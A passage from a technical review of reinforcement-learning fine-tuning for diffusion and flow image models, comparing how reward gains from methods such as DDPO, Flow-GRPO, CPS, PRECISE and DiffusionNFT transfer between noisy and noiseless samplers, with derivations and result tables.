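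Training at η = 1.2 gave the best ODE score, and Sheng and colleagues recommend that value. When they trained on PickScore instead, η = 1.2 again gave the best PickScore without noise, but only narrowly (21.17, compared with 21.11 at η = 1.0 and 21.10 at η = 1.5). The aesthetic score was highest at η = 1.5. They report no error bars or repeated runs, so the ranking could change with another random seed. A higher reward after a fixed number of updates could also come from better exploration during training rather than better transfer.

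At η = 1.2, the paper gives base scores for both samplers, so the retained gain can be calculated for the animal names and for a set of 300 detailed descriptions of animals, vehicles, furniture and landscapes. Both runs trained on ImageReward.

| Prompts | Training steps | ODE | Noisy | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal names | 0 | 0.382 | 0.539 | |
| Animal names | 100 | 0.668 | 0.805 | 1.08 |
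| Animal names | 200 | 0.915 | 1.031 | 1.08 |
| Detailed descriptions | 0 | 0.347 | 0.470 | |
| Detailed descriptions | 100 | 0.763 | 0.872 | 1.03 |
| Detailed descriptions | 200 | 1.086 | 1.174 | 1.05 |

Removing the noise did not reduce the gain in either case, but the precision is limited because individual images varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 for the tuned model on animal names. If each average came from one independent image per prompt, the retained gain of 1.08 would have a standard error of about 0.16. Using the same starting noise before and after training could reduce this error.

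Sheng and colleagues conclude that richer prompts reduce the reward gap. The gap was smaller for the detailed prompts after training, but it was already smaller before training (0.123 compared with 0.157). Based on mean scores, training reduced the gap by about a quarter for both sets of prompts. Under the ODE, the detailed prompts did produce a larger gain (0.74 compared with 0.53).

The Gaussian model with a linear reward predicts that noiseless generation keeps only 2/(1 + η²) = 0.82 of the reward gain from training at η = 1.2. Dropping the KL penalty, as DDPO does, leaves this prediction unchanged. A small shift of the score at noise time s changes the noisy sampler's mean in proportion to e^(−η²s). Gradient ascent would therefore learn a shift proportional to e^(−η²s) if it could adjust every noise level separately and with equal weight.

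An image network shares its weights across noise levels, so a change that makes a dog look better at one level probably helps at neighboring levels too. This could bring the learned shift closer to the shift a true score would produce than the Gaussian calculation suggests. The experiment does not test that explanation, and with a standard error near 0.16, its result does not clearly exclude 0.82.

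### A longer run and its collapse

Sheng and colleagues also trained on PickScore at η = 1.2 until the reward collapsed. The retained gain, calculated here from the two PickScore columns, is more informative in this run because the gains are larger. The last two columns show the noisy score minus the ODE score on rewards not used in training.

| Training steps | PickScore, noisy | PickScore, ODE | Retained gain | ImageReward gap | Aesthetic gap |
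|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.823 | 20.730 | | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| 200 | 21.310 | 21.165 | 0.89 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| 400 | 21.647 | 21.500 | 0.93 | 0.102 | 0.078 |
| 600 | 21.901 | 21.783 | 0.98 | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| 800 | 22.068 | 21.883 | 0.93 | 0.057 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | 22.265 | 22.172 | 1.00 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 1,200 | 22.306 | 22.195 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| 1,400 | 22.417 | 22.318 | 1.00 | 0.020 | −0.010 |
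| 1,476 | 18.920 | 17.044 | | 0.564 | 0.685 |

By step 1,000, PickScore had risen by 1.44 under both samplers, so the whole gain remained without sampling noise. This is the paper's strongest evidence that gains from ordinary DDPO training at η = 1.2 can transfer to the ODE.

In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Sheng and colleagues write that "reward gaps consistently narrow over training". In this run, that is true of ImageReward and the aesthetic score, and the HPSv2 gap also fell, from 0.0047 to 0.0011. The gap on PickScore itself was almost the same at step 1,400 (0.099) as before training (0.093), though it was larger in between. When the noisy sampler already scores higher before training, full transfer of the reward gains to the noiseless sampler leaves the gap unchanged.

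The other gaps closed because the images generated without noise improved more. On ImageReward, the ODE sampler's score rose 0.14 more than the noisy sampler's over 1,400 steps. Fresh noise may have been correcting flaws in the base model's images that fine-tuning later removed. Or the tuned model's images may have become so alike that the sampler mattered less. The paper does not report diversity, which would help decide between these explanations.

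Between steps 1,400 and 1,476, PickScore fell far below the base model's value under both samplers, ending 3.69 lower with the ODE sampler and 1.90 lower with the noisy one. The gaps between samplers also widened on all the other scores, reaching 0.0308 on HPSv2. The paper reports a PickScore gap of 0.907 at this point, although its two means differ by 1.876, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. By either figure, the gap is several times larger than before.

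A badly damaged network could plausibly produce this pattern, because score errors build up more without noise, as they did in the exactly solvable model. A developer who monitors only the noisy training reward could therefore underestimate the damage users will see.

The gaps did not predict the collapse. They were close to their smallest values at steps 1,200 and 1,400, when both samplers also had their highest PickScores. A small reward gap means that two samplers get similar rewards, which can happen even when further training is about to ruin the model. This was a single run without a KL penalty, so it does not show how often collapse happens or whether a penalty would keep the gap small.

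### MixGRPO on FLUX.1

The second experiment used a larger model, FLUX.1, with the reinforcement-learning method MixGRPO, which adds noise in a moving window of denoising steps and runs the remaining steps as an ODE. MixGRPO is a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each image's reward with those of other images for the same prompt. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers on GRPO for generative models since mid-2025 and lists the choice between ODE and SDE sampling as one of seven areas of work.

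Sheng and colleagues trained with 15 denoising steps and groups of 12 images. The reward weighted ImageReward, PickScore, an HPS score and Unified Reward equally. They tracked ImageReward and the HPS score for pure ODE sampling and for the mixed sampler used in training. At η = 1.2, the ODE consistently scored higher on ImageReward than the mixed sampler, the reverse of the DDPO result. The gap on both scores shrank towards zero during training. Training at η = 1.2 also gave higher scores than training at η = 1.0.

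The step count may explain the change of direction. Noisy samplers usually need more steps than ODE samplers, and 15 is far fewer than the 50 used with DDPO. The base model, training method and rewards also differ between the two experiments, so the cause is unclear. The mixed sampler is already noiseless for part of each run, so the change of sampler is smaller here than in the DDPO test. Sheng and colleagues plot the scores as moving averages over training and give no untuned baseline for each sampler, so readers cannot calculate how much of the gain is retained. The image quality comparison also uses the training prompts and two of the training rewards, so it does not show whether the improvement extends to new prompts or other measures of quality.

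Neither experiment varies the step count after training. Sheng and colleagues list as a finding that ODE sampling often beats SDE sampling when there are few denoising steps, but they report no comparison across step counts. They mention that higher-order ODE solvers are commonly used for fast generation, but they don't test one. The full transfer they found with DDPO therefore applies only to removing the noise at 50 steps. Users would often cut the steps and change the solver at the same time.

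They did not use human raters either. With DDPO, the reward models usually scored the noisy images higher, but Sheng and colleagues describe the noiseless images in their examples as having better detail. If people generally agree with them, the gap in reward overstates what users lose when the noise is removed, and removing it may even improve the images for them.

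## Flow-GRPO: training on few noisy steps, generating with many noiseless ones

Sheng and colleagues removed the noise after training but, with DDPO, kept the step count at 50. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a widely used recipe for flow models, changes both. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) on images made in 10 noisy steps, then generated images in 40 noiseless steps. Scores rose sharply on every task the model was trained for, which is the main evidence that a gain can survive a deliberate change of both noise level and step count.

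The papers in this section use t for the noise level, which runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a clean image, the reverse of the direction used so far. A noised image is (1 − t) times the clean image plus t times the noise.

### A group of images per prompt

A flow model's ODE steps have no probabilities for reinforcement learning to adjust, so Flow-GRPO adds noise of size σ = a√(t/(1 − t)). The authors use a = 0.7, which corresponds to η ≈ 0.5, half the standard DDPM amount. A step of length Δ is

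x′ = x − vΔ − (σ²Δ/2t) ε̂ + σ√Δ w

Here v is the network's velocity, ε̂ = x + (1 − t)v is the resulting estimate of the noise in x, and w is fresh Gaussian noise. The first two terms are the ordinary ODE step. The third removes some of the old noise to offset the fresh noise added by the fourth.

For each prompt, the method generates 24 images and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes every step of an above-average image more likely and every step of a below-average image less likely, with the same clipping as PPO. The group mean replaces the value network that PPO usually needs. An optional KL penalty keeps each step close to the original model's step. Both steps are Gaussians with the same variance, so the penalty is the squared distance between their means, divided by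 2σ²Δ.

### Ten steps in training, forty in use

Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three rewards. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, color and position. The text-rendering reward compares the words in the image with the words in the prompt, letter by letter. The third reward is PickScore. The table gives scores on test prompts.

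| Reward | SD3.5-M | Tuned, with KL penalty | Tuned, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Text rendering | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.41 |

The evaluation used 40 steps, the model's default. Liu and colleagues specify the ODE sampler only for the sample images they show from different stages of training. However, Wang and Yu (2025) followed the same setup in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* and state that their evaluation adds no noise.

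The GenEval gain also extended beyond the training prompts. The score rose from 0.64 to 0.90 on 20 kinds of object left out of training. A model trained to draw two to four objects improved from 0.13 to 0.48 on prompts for five or six.

The KL penalty made little difference to the rewards, but training without it reduced either image quality or diversity. Without the penalty, the GenEval model's score on DeQA, a measure of visible image defects, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 on a general set of prompts, and its ImageReward fell from 0.87 to 0.44. With the penalty, DeQA was 4.01 and ImageReward rose to 1.03. The PickScore model kept its image quality without the penalty, but different random seeds gave nearly identical images.

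Liu and colleagues compared training with 40, 10 and 5 sampling steps, without the KL penalty. Going from 40 steps to 10 made training more than four times as fast on all three tasks and did not lower the final reward. Going down to 5 did not consistently speed up training further and sometimes slowed it, so they chose 10.

This ablation shows that a developer who will generate with 40 steps loses nothing measurable by training with 10. It doesn't isolate the effect of removing the noise, because all the models trained with noise.

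It doesn't give the retained gain either, which also requires scores for the original and tuned models under the 10-step noisy sampler. The retained gain could look low even if users lose nothing, because coarse noisy steps also lower the original model's score, as they did with Adjoint Matching.

GenEval also has a maximum score of 1, which can hide differences between samplers. In the exactly solvable model, an ideal network trained at η = 0.5 overshoots its target by 60% when the noise is removed. A model that already scores 0.95 on GenEval can gain at most 0.05 more, so such an overshoot would be hard to see. PickScore leaves more room, but without scores under the training sampler, we can't tell from the 1.59-point gain whether the model overshoots.

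### DanceGRPO and constant noise

In *DanceGRPO*, published the same month, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to video as well as images. They also trained with noise and evaluated with ODE samplers. The HPS-v2.1 score of Stable Diffusion v1.4 rose from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.297 for DDPO. The motion-quality score of HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, rose from 1.37 to 3.85. Gains therefore survived the removal of noise across quite different models, although these results also lack scores under the training sampler.

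DanceGRPO differs from Flow-GRPO in where its randomness comes from. It starts all images for a prompt from the same noise, because Xue and colleagues found that separate starts led to unstable training and reward hacking on video. For flow models, the sampler then adds only a little noise of constant size, usually σ = 0.3, so the images being compared differ relatively little. If the data were standard normal, two outputs from the same start would have a correlation of about 0.87, compared with zero under Flow-GRPO's schedule with very small steps.

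More noise would give more varied groups, but Xue and colleagues report that noise levels above 0.3 sometimes lead to noisy images after training. They generate images with ODE samplers, which add no noise during sampling, so the grain must come from some effect of the noisy training that remained in the weights.

### The extra noise in an Euler step

A dataset containing a single image z shows how coarse noisy steps go wrong even with a perfect network. Every noised image is (1 − t)z + tε, so the network can recover both parts exactly: v = ε − z and ε̂ = ε. Putting these into the Flow-GRPO step, with t′ = t − Δ as the new noise level, gives

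x′ = (1 − t′)z + (t′ − σ²Δ/2t) ε + σ√Δ w

The image has the right weight. The old and fresh noise are independent, so their variances add, and the total noise coefficient is

√((t′ − σ²Δ/2t)² + σ²Δ)

It should be t′. Squaring it and subtracting t′² leaves an excess variance of

σ²Δ²/t + (σ²Δ/2t)²

which is positive whenever the sampler adds noise.

For the step from t = 0.5 to 0.4, the correct noise coefficient is 0.40. At Flow-GRPO's scale of a = 0.7, the step reduces the old noise to 0.351 and adds fresh noise of 0.221. These combine in quadrature to 0.415, which is about 4% too high. At the memoryless scale of a = √2, the old noise falls to 0.2 and the fresh noise is 0.447, so the total is 0.490, about 22% too high.

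The table also includes a step a quarter as long (as in a run of 40 equal steps) and the last step of each run. The calculation assumes the noise level was correct at the start of each step.

| Step | Correct noise | a = 0.7 | a = √2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.415 | 0.490 |
| 0.5 to 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.480 |
| 0.1 to 0 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.186 |
| 0.025 to 0 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.044 |

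In the middle of generation, the excess variance is proportional to Δ², so it nearly disappears at 40 steps. The last step is worse because it should remove all the noise but adds some instead. The sampler adds that noise after the final call to the network, so training can't remove it from the image that the reward model scores.

This agrees with what Liu and colleagues saw in SD3.5-M's images. They could not tell noisy and noiseless samples apart at 40 steps, but with 10 or 5 noisy steps, colors drifted and fine details blurred. They argue that training still works because the method uses only relative rewards. If all 24 images carry similar grain, the better ones can still score higher than the rest.

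How well this works should depend on the reward. An object detector can count giraffes in a grainy image, but a model of human taste may rank grainy images badly. Wang and Yu make the second point and attribute slower learning on preference rewards to the noise.

The noise in the middle of generation could also affect transfer. A network whose inputs are noisier than t implies may learn to remove more noise than it should at that t. A noiseless sampler would then remove too much and produce overly smooth images. Xue and colleagues describe noisy images instead, so this can't be the only effect.

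### Coefficients-preserving sampling

Wang and Yu's solution, coefficients-preserving sampling (CPS), borrows from DDIM. It predicts the clean image, x̂₀ = x − tv, and then noises it to exactly the next level:

x′ = (1 − t′) x̂₀ + t′ cos(πq/2) ε̂ + t′ sin(πq/2) w

The setting q, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the noise is fresh. The squares of the cosine and sine add up to 1, so in the single-image example the total noise after each step is always t′. At the last step t′ is 0, so no noise is left.

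*Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same reinforcement-learning objective works with either sampler, because the steps are still Gaussian and only their mean and variance change. Wang and Yu's only other change is to drop the division by the variance from the log-probability, because the variance approaches zero at the end of sampling and CPS otherwise fails to converge. When they did the same to Flow-GRPO, it learned faster at first but ended at about the same score, so the change probably doesn't explain CPS's advantage.

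They compared the samplers under several combinations of training and evaluation steps, always without noise in the evaluations below.

| Model and reward | Training steps | Evaluation steps | Base | Flow-GRPO | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 6 | 28 | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, PickScore | 4 | 4 | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
| SD3.5-M, GenEval with KL penalty | 10 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

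The step count changes even more in the first row than in Flow-GRPO itself, and the gain is clear with both samplers. The two samplers tie on GenEval, as one would expect if grain has little effect on the detector, but CPS reached that score sooner.

Wang and Yu also state that Flow-GRPO's sampler causes a larger mismatch between training and use than CPS does. Their evidence is that CPS's training images look cleaner and score higher early in training. This shows that CPS's training images are closer to the images generated in use, but not that more of the learned improvement carries over.

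Judging by the two PickScore rows, the main benefit of CPS may not be protecting gains from a change of step count. If it were, CPS should lead by more when the step count changes, but it leads by 0.35 when the count rises from 6 to 28 and by 0.39 when it stays at 4. The comparison is rough because the models differ, and one of them, FLUX.1-schnell, is distilled for few steps. Both evaluations also remove the noise, so CPS could still help preserve gains through that change.

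Wang and Yu write that the higher-scoring images often contain too much detail, which they regard as a way of exploiting the reward model.

### The variance that CPS loses

CPS is exact when the dataset is a single image. In a real dataset, several clean images could have produced the same x, and x̂₀ is their average. CPS adds noise to this average instead of to one of the possible images, so it leaves out the variation among them. *PRECISE* (2026) proves that this shrinks the variance of the samples.

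For one-dimensional data, the variance lost in one step is

[(1 − t′) − k(1 − t)/t]² · Var(clean value given x)

where k is the coefficient of the old noise ε̂. In CPS, k is t′ cos(πq/2). At the common setting q = 0.7, fresh noise makes up 79% of the noise variance after every step, however short the step is. The bracket therefore does not shrink to zero as the steps get shorter, and adding steps repeats the loss instead of curing it.

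*PRECISE* shows this with points spread equally over two rings of radius 0.5 and 1. Even with 1,280 steps and a nearly exact network, CPS puts too many points on the inner ring.

For the same reason, q does not correspond to a fixed η. For the step that starts at t = 0.5, q = 0.7 is equivalent to η ≈ 1.4 in a run of ten equal steps and η ≈ 2.8 in a run of forty. Changing the step count in CPS with q fixed therefore also changes the amount of noise. Wang and Yu describe a variant whose noise shrinks with the step length, but they did not use it as their main method because they wanted varied samples.

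### How PRECISE takes a step

The PRECISE sampler goes back to the SDE and asks what can safely stay fixed during a step. Euler's method fixes the velocity and score, although fresh noise changes both immediately. PRECISE fixes the predicted clean image, which should change less because the network's whole task is to see past the noise. It then solves the rest of the equation exactly:

x′ = (1 − t′) x̂₀ + t′ρ ε̂ + t′√(1 − ρ²) w, with ρ = (t′(1 − t) / (t(1 − t′)))^(a²/2)

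This has the same form as CPS and preserves the coefficients. But unlike in CPS, ρ approaches 1 as the step gets shorter, so short steps replace little of the old noise. The amount of fresh noise is the same as in gDDIM, the sampler that Sheng and colleagues used with Stable Diffusion.

PRECISE therefore loses variance too, but the loss fades with more steps. For standard normal data and a perfect network, one step from t = 0.5 gives these variances at the samplers' default settings (q = 0.7 for CPS, a = 1.5 for PRECISE):

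| Step | Correct variance | CPS | PRECISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.520 | 0.432 | 0.460 |
| 0.5 to 0.475 | 0.501 | 0.453 | 0.496 |

When the step is a quarter as long, PRECISE's loss falls from 12% to 1%, but CPS's falls only from 17% to 10%. The loss also occurs four times as often, because a run with shorter steps takes four times as many.

Freezing the clean image is an approximation on a real model. To measure its error, the researchers ran SD3.5-M with 400 small steps inside each of the ten large ones and used the result as a reference. Over the eight middle steps, a single PRECISE step differed from the reference by 0.048 on average, compared with 0.485 for a single Euler step. Both used a = 1.5, so Flow-GRPO's error at its usual a = 0.7 is smaller than 0.485. PRECISE's error went from about 70 times smaller than Euler's to less than 3 times smaller near the clean end.

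The choice of a affects transfer as well as accuracy. In the *PRECISE* analysis, the score term adds extra denoising by the network, which the fresh noise then cancels. The ratio of this extra denoising to the ordinary progress of the ODE is a²/2, or η². Flow-GRPO's ratio is about 0.25. PRECISE's default of a = 1.5 raises it to about 1.1, or η ≈ 1.06, which is very close to the memoryless schedule. In the exactly solvable model with a linear reward, an ideal network trained at that level keeps 94% of its gain when the noise is removed. A sampler that stays accurate at high noise could therefore help the gains from ten-step training transfer by letting developers train near η = 1, though *PRECISE* does not test this.

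### What the PRECISE experiments measured

The main experiments trained SD3.5-M on PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 together, with no KL penalty and no classifier-free guidance. One set of runs used 10 steps per image for 3,000 training iterations, and the other used 30 steps for 1,000 iterations. Each run took about three days on eight GPUs. Another set of runs trained FLUX.2 Klein, a 4-billion-parameter model, with 20 steps for 1,000 iterations. The table gives the final PickScores.

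| Training sampler | SD3.5-M, 10 steps | SD3.5-M, 30 steps | FLUX.2 Klein, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 22.428 | 22.237 | not tested |
| Flow-GRPO | 23.242 | 23.227 | 22.591 |
| CPS | 23.670 | 23.288 | 22.486 |
| PRECISE | 23.745 | 23.421 | 22.791 |

DanceGRPO's 30-step score comes from iteration 600, before its training became unstable.

PRECISE also needed fewer training iterations to match the best score that any earlier sampler reached. The reduction was 14.2–22.1% on SD3.5-M at 10 steps, 13.1–53.2% at 30 steps, and 18.4–46.3% on FLUX.2 Klein, depending on the reward. Training time falls by about as much because the sampler adds almost no overhead.

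The evaluations used the same step count as training, so they don't test how well the gains survive a change of step count. The paper does not state whether the evaluation sampler added noise. If it did, part of PRECISE's lead could come from cleaner evaluation images instead of better weights. The paper reports that Flow-GRPO's 10-step images still show noise artifacts after training, which could result from either a noisy evaluation sampler or a lasting change in the network.

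A separate ablation trained on PickScore alone with 6, 10, 20 and 30 steps, again evaluating each model with the step count used in training. PRECISE did best at every count, and Flow-GRPO did much worse at 6 steps. This fits the excess-noise calculation, in which the error grows with the square of the step length. The results show which sampler works better for training with few steps, but the ablation didn't test a model trained with 6 steps at 30 steps.

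Another ablation tried to separate the two changes that distinguish PRECISE from DanceGRPO. Replacing the Euler step raised PickScore by 0.826, and replacing the constant noise with the new schedule raised it by another 0.491. However, the first change also increased the noise scale from 0.3 to 0.7, so some of its gain may come from better exploration rather than more accurate steps.

All of these comparisons use one training run per setting. The paper's error bars, about 0.01 or less on PickScore, come from repeating the evaluation, so they don't include variation between training runs.

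### MixGRPO: noise in only a few steps

A developer can use fewer noisy steps instead of making them more accurate. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a moving window of 4 noisy steps, and training adjusts only the probabilities of those steps. On FLUX.1-dev, generation takes 25 steps. The window starts at the beginning of generation, where the image is noisiest, and moves forward by one step every 25 training iterations, so the early steps, which determine the layout of the image, are trained first.

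This took 151 seconds per iteration, about half of DanceGRPO's 291. It raised ImageReward from the original model's 1.088 to 1.629, while DanceGRPO reached 1.436.

MixGRPO's design brings training closer to noiseless generation, since 21 of the 25 steps are noiseless. It also avoids most of the grain. In the single-image example, a final ODE step removes all the noise left by earlier steps. MixGRPO trains for at most 300 iterations, so its window of noisy steps never reaches the last ten steps, and every training image ends with at least ten noiseless ones.

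That may be why CPS adds little here. When Li and colleagues used it inside the window, ImageReward rose from 1.629 to 1.645 and HPS-v2.1 from 0.367 to 0.369.

They also tested a change of step count, training SD3.5-M with 10 steps and evaluating it with 40. HPS-v2.1 rose from 0.307 to 0.342, compared with 0.331 for Flow-GRPO, and ImageReward rose from 1.163 to 1.485, compared with 1.457. The gains survived the change, but the lead over Flow-GRPO doesn't separate any benefit in transfer from the benefit of better training. Sheng and colleagues compared MixGRPO's training sampler directly with pure ODE sampling, but kept the step count the same.

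A faster version, MixGRPO-Flash, replaces the ODE steps after the window with fewer steps of DPM-Solver++, a higher-order solver. Its ImageReward was 1.528, still well above the original model's. Also using fewer, longer steps before the window did much more harm to training. ImageReward fell to 1.235, and PickScore dropped to 0.223, below the original model's 0.227. Li and colleagues explain that errors made before the window change the images on which the noisy steps operate, and the added noise then amplifies those errors.

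### Better transfer or faster training?

The experiments give good evidence that cleaner samplers speed up training on preference rewards and often raise the final score. We don't yet know whether they improve transfer, because none of these papers scores both the original and tuned models under both the training sampler and the one used for generation. A higher final noiseless score can mean that the model learned more, that more of what it learned carried over, or both.

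To separate these, an experiment would train SD3.5-M with Euler, CPS and PRECISE steps, using the same step count and matching the noise as closely as possible. The default noise settings, 0.7 for Flow-GRPO and 1.5 for PRECISE, differ by more than a factor of two, so comparing runs at those defaults confounds accuracy with the amount of noise. Matching the noise in CPS would mean adjusting q from step to step, because a fixed q corresponds to different values of η during generation.

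Each tuned model and the original would then need to be scored with its own 10-step noisy sampler, with 10 ODE steps and with 40 ODE steps. Comparing the first two scores would show the effect of removing the noise, and comparing the last two would show the effect of adding steps. Subtracting the original model's score from the tuned model's under each sampler would give the gain from tuning.

The comparison should also match checkpoints by their gain measured with 40 noisy steps, where every sampler except CPS closely follows the same equation, rather than by training time. If the matched checkpoints score the same with 40 noiseless steps, the cleaner samplers only shorten training. If the Euler-trained model scores lower, or reaches the same reward with worse image quality, coarse noise has changed what the network learned, and training speed alone does not explain the difference. Repeating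 the runs at η = 0.5 and η = 1 would show whether training near the memoryless schedule helps as much at ten steps as the continuous-time theory predicts.

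## Fine-tuning methods that do not use the sampler's step probabilities

Flow-GRPO needs a probability for every denoising step, so it has to use a noisy sampler during training. Other methods need only the finished images. They add fresh noise to an image and train the network to predict the velocity, as in pretraining. A reward or a human preference determines how strongly each image affects training and whether it moves the network toward or away from that image. A sampler still has to produce the images, but the loss contains neither a step size nor η, which suggests the tuned network should work with any sampler.

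### Why noised images favor a true score

As in the Flow-GRPO papers, t is the noise level here, so a noised image is xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε and the network's target is v = ε − x₀. Suppose each finished image x₀ counts with a positive weight W(x₀). The loss

E[W(x₀) |v_θ(xₜ, t) − v|²]

is smallest when the network outputs the weighted average of v over all the images that could have produced xₜ. That average is the true velocity of the image distribution reweighted by W. With W = exp(r/β), it is the velocity of the tilted distribution, which Adjoint Matching can reach only by training with the memoryless schedule. In the exactly solvable model, this loss gives the correct mean output at every η.

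The argument requires positive weights, which can make a bad image count less but cannot push the network away from it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *DiffusionNFT* that rewards collapsed almost instantly when they removed the loss term for bad images. The methods below all push the network away from bad images, so the argument does not cover them.

### Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO adapts direct preference optimization (DPO) from language models. It trains on pairs of images for the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. The standard dataset, Pick-a-Pic v2, has 851,293 pairs from early models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, according to *Linear-DPO* (2026). The model generates no images during training, so there is no training sampler and the retained gain is undefined. A tester could only compare gains across different samplers.

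DPO uses β log(p_θ(x)/p_base(x)) as an implicit reward and trains the model to give the preferred image a higher reward than the rejected one. A diffusion model's p_θ(x) is the total probability of all noisy paths that end at x, so Diffusion-DPO compares the probabilities of whole paths instead. But the dataset contains only finished images, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, explains that the distribution of paths leading to a given image generally has no closed form and takes a lot of compute to sample.

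Diffusion-DPO therefore makes two approximations, which *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) sets out. It replaces the unknown path with the ordinary noising process, and then uses Jensen's inequality to replace the sum over the path with one random noise level. For a flow model, let

e = |v − v_θ(xₜ, t)|² − |v − v_base(xₜ, t)|²

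be the tuned network's error on an image minus the base network's error. Up to a weight that depends on the noise level, the loss is

−log sigmoid(−βT [e(preferred) − e(rejected)])

where T is the number of steps in the path. Training lowers the error on preferred images relative to the error on rejected ones.

With a perfect base model and the memoryless schedule, the first approximation is exact both before training and at the ideal optimum. Under that schedule, the base model exactly reverses the noising process, and tilting by a reward on the finished image does not change this. Errors come from partly trained models and from imperfect base models. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) calls these errors "non-negligible" and reports better results on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 when it recovers the path by running DDIM backwards.

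*Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) instead stores the starting noise that produced each image and mixes the image with that noise. It argues that this approximates the path more closely. But this could make noisy sampling less reliable, because the formula that converts a velocity into a score holds only if the noise is independent of the image, and the starting noise that produced an image is generally not independent of it.

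The second approximation matters more for transfer, because each noise level now has to explain the whole preference by itself. In the exactly solvable model, suppose both images in a pair come from the base model and people choose between them with log-odds equal to a times the difference. For a small a, β = 1 and noise times drawn uniformly up to T, the best score shift is

δ(s) = a(e^s − e^(−s)) / (2T)

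This shift grows as the noise increases, whereas the true shift, a·e^(−s), shrinks. Heavily noised images retain little of the original, so the network needs a larger shift to account for the same preference. At T = 5, the mean output is 0.90a with standard noise but 14.6a without noise. At T = 2.7, roughly the range that Stable Diffusion uses, the figures are 0.82a and 2.4a.

Shared weights and early stopping make such a large overshoot unlikely in a real network, but the calculation shows that a loss on freshly noised images does not always favor a true score.

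*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's ImageReward score from 0.51 to 0.76 on Pick-a-Pic prompts and from 0.60 to 0.95 on PartiPrompts. These gains are large enough to make a comparison across samplers informative.

### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT uses a reward model instead of fixed pairs. For each prompt, the current model generates 24 images, and the method converts their rewards to values r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. It then noises the images and trains the network v_θ with the loss

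r |v₊ − v|² + (1 − r) |v₋ − v|²

where v₊ = (1 − β)v_old + βv_θ and v₋ = (1 + β)v_old − βv_θ. Here v_old is the network that generated the images, and β sets the step size rather than a KL penalty. Good images pull v₊ towards their targets. Bad images do the same to v₋, which lies on the opposite side of v_old, so they push v_θ away.

Zheng and colleagues derive the best v_θ. In terms of the score, their result is a shift of

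(2/β) ∇ E[r | xₜ]

The true shift for a distribution tilted by exp(2r/β) is ∇ log E[exp(2r/β) | xₜ]. The two shifts nearly agree when 2r/β varies little between images, but can differ greatly otherwise. Zheng and colleagues used β = 1 for most single-reward runs and β = 0.1 when training on several rewards together.

The table shows the effect in the one-dimensional model with data N(0,1), a long noising time and the reward r = 1 − 0.05x², which favors values near zero. It gives the output variance after one round of training to the exact optimum.

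| β | Tilted distribution | ODE sampling | Standard noise (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.819 | 0.824 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.135 | 0.245 |

At β = 1, the choice of sampler makes little difference. At β = 0.1, both samplers concentrate the outputs too much, and the reward gain with noise is 87% of the gain without it.

Actual training takes many small steps and updates v_old gradually, which should help. For a very small step, the shift above exactly matches the change in the true score when the distribution tilts slightly. A network that starts as a true score would therefore remain one if every step were tiny and free of error.

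### Whether the loss corrects a drifting network

Zheng and colleagues argue that their loss keeps the network consistent with the noising process, so that it remains the velocity of the images it generates. Their derivation assumes that v_old already has this property. Without that assumption, let v̄ be the true velocity of the generated images and ρ the average r given xₜ. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives

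v_θ − v_old = (1/β) [2 Cov(r, v | xₜ) + (2ρ − 1)(v̄ − v_old)]

The covariance term improves the reward. The other term moves the network towards the true velocity where ρ is above 0.5 and away from it where ρ is below 0.5. These effects roughly cancel on average because the method centers r on 0.5 for each prompt. At high noise, xₜ carries little information about which image it came from, so ρ is close to 0.5 and both effects nearly vanish. The loss can therefore preserve a true velocity through small steps, but it does not reliably restore one after errors have accumulated.

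Centering also affects how much the network learns the sampler's flaws. If the generated images contain grain, a loss with positive weights teaches the network to produce grain, which a perfectly portable network would then reproduce under every sampler. With centered rewards, the network learns mainly from differences between better and worse images, so flaws that all the images share matter less, but flaws that affect the reward still matter.

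Zheng and colleagues compared samplers for generating the training images. ODE samplers did better than noisy ones, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to noise. A second-order ODE solver did slightly better than a first-order one on GenEval and about the same on PickScore. The loss works with images from any sampler, but the final reward still depends on the choice of sampler.

### Advantage-weighted matching

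*Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler loss, the pretraining loss for each image multiplied by that image's advantage, which is negative for below-average images. The advantages for each prompt average to zero, so the pull towards a true velocity roughly cancels here too. An added penalty for moving away from a running average of the network's recent weights slows the drift but does not define a true score.

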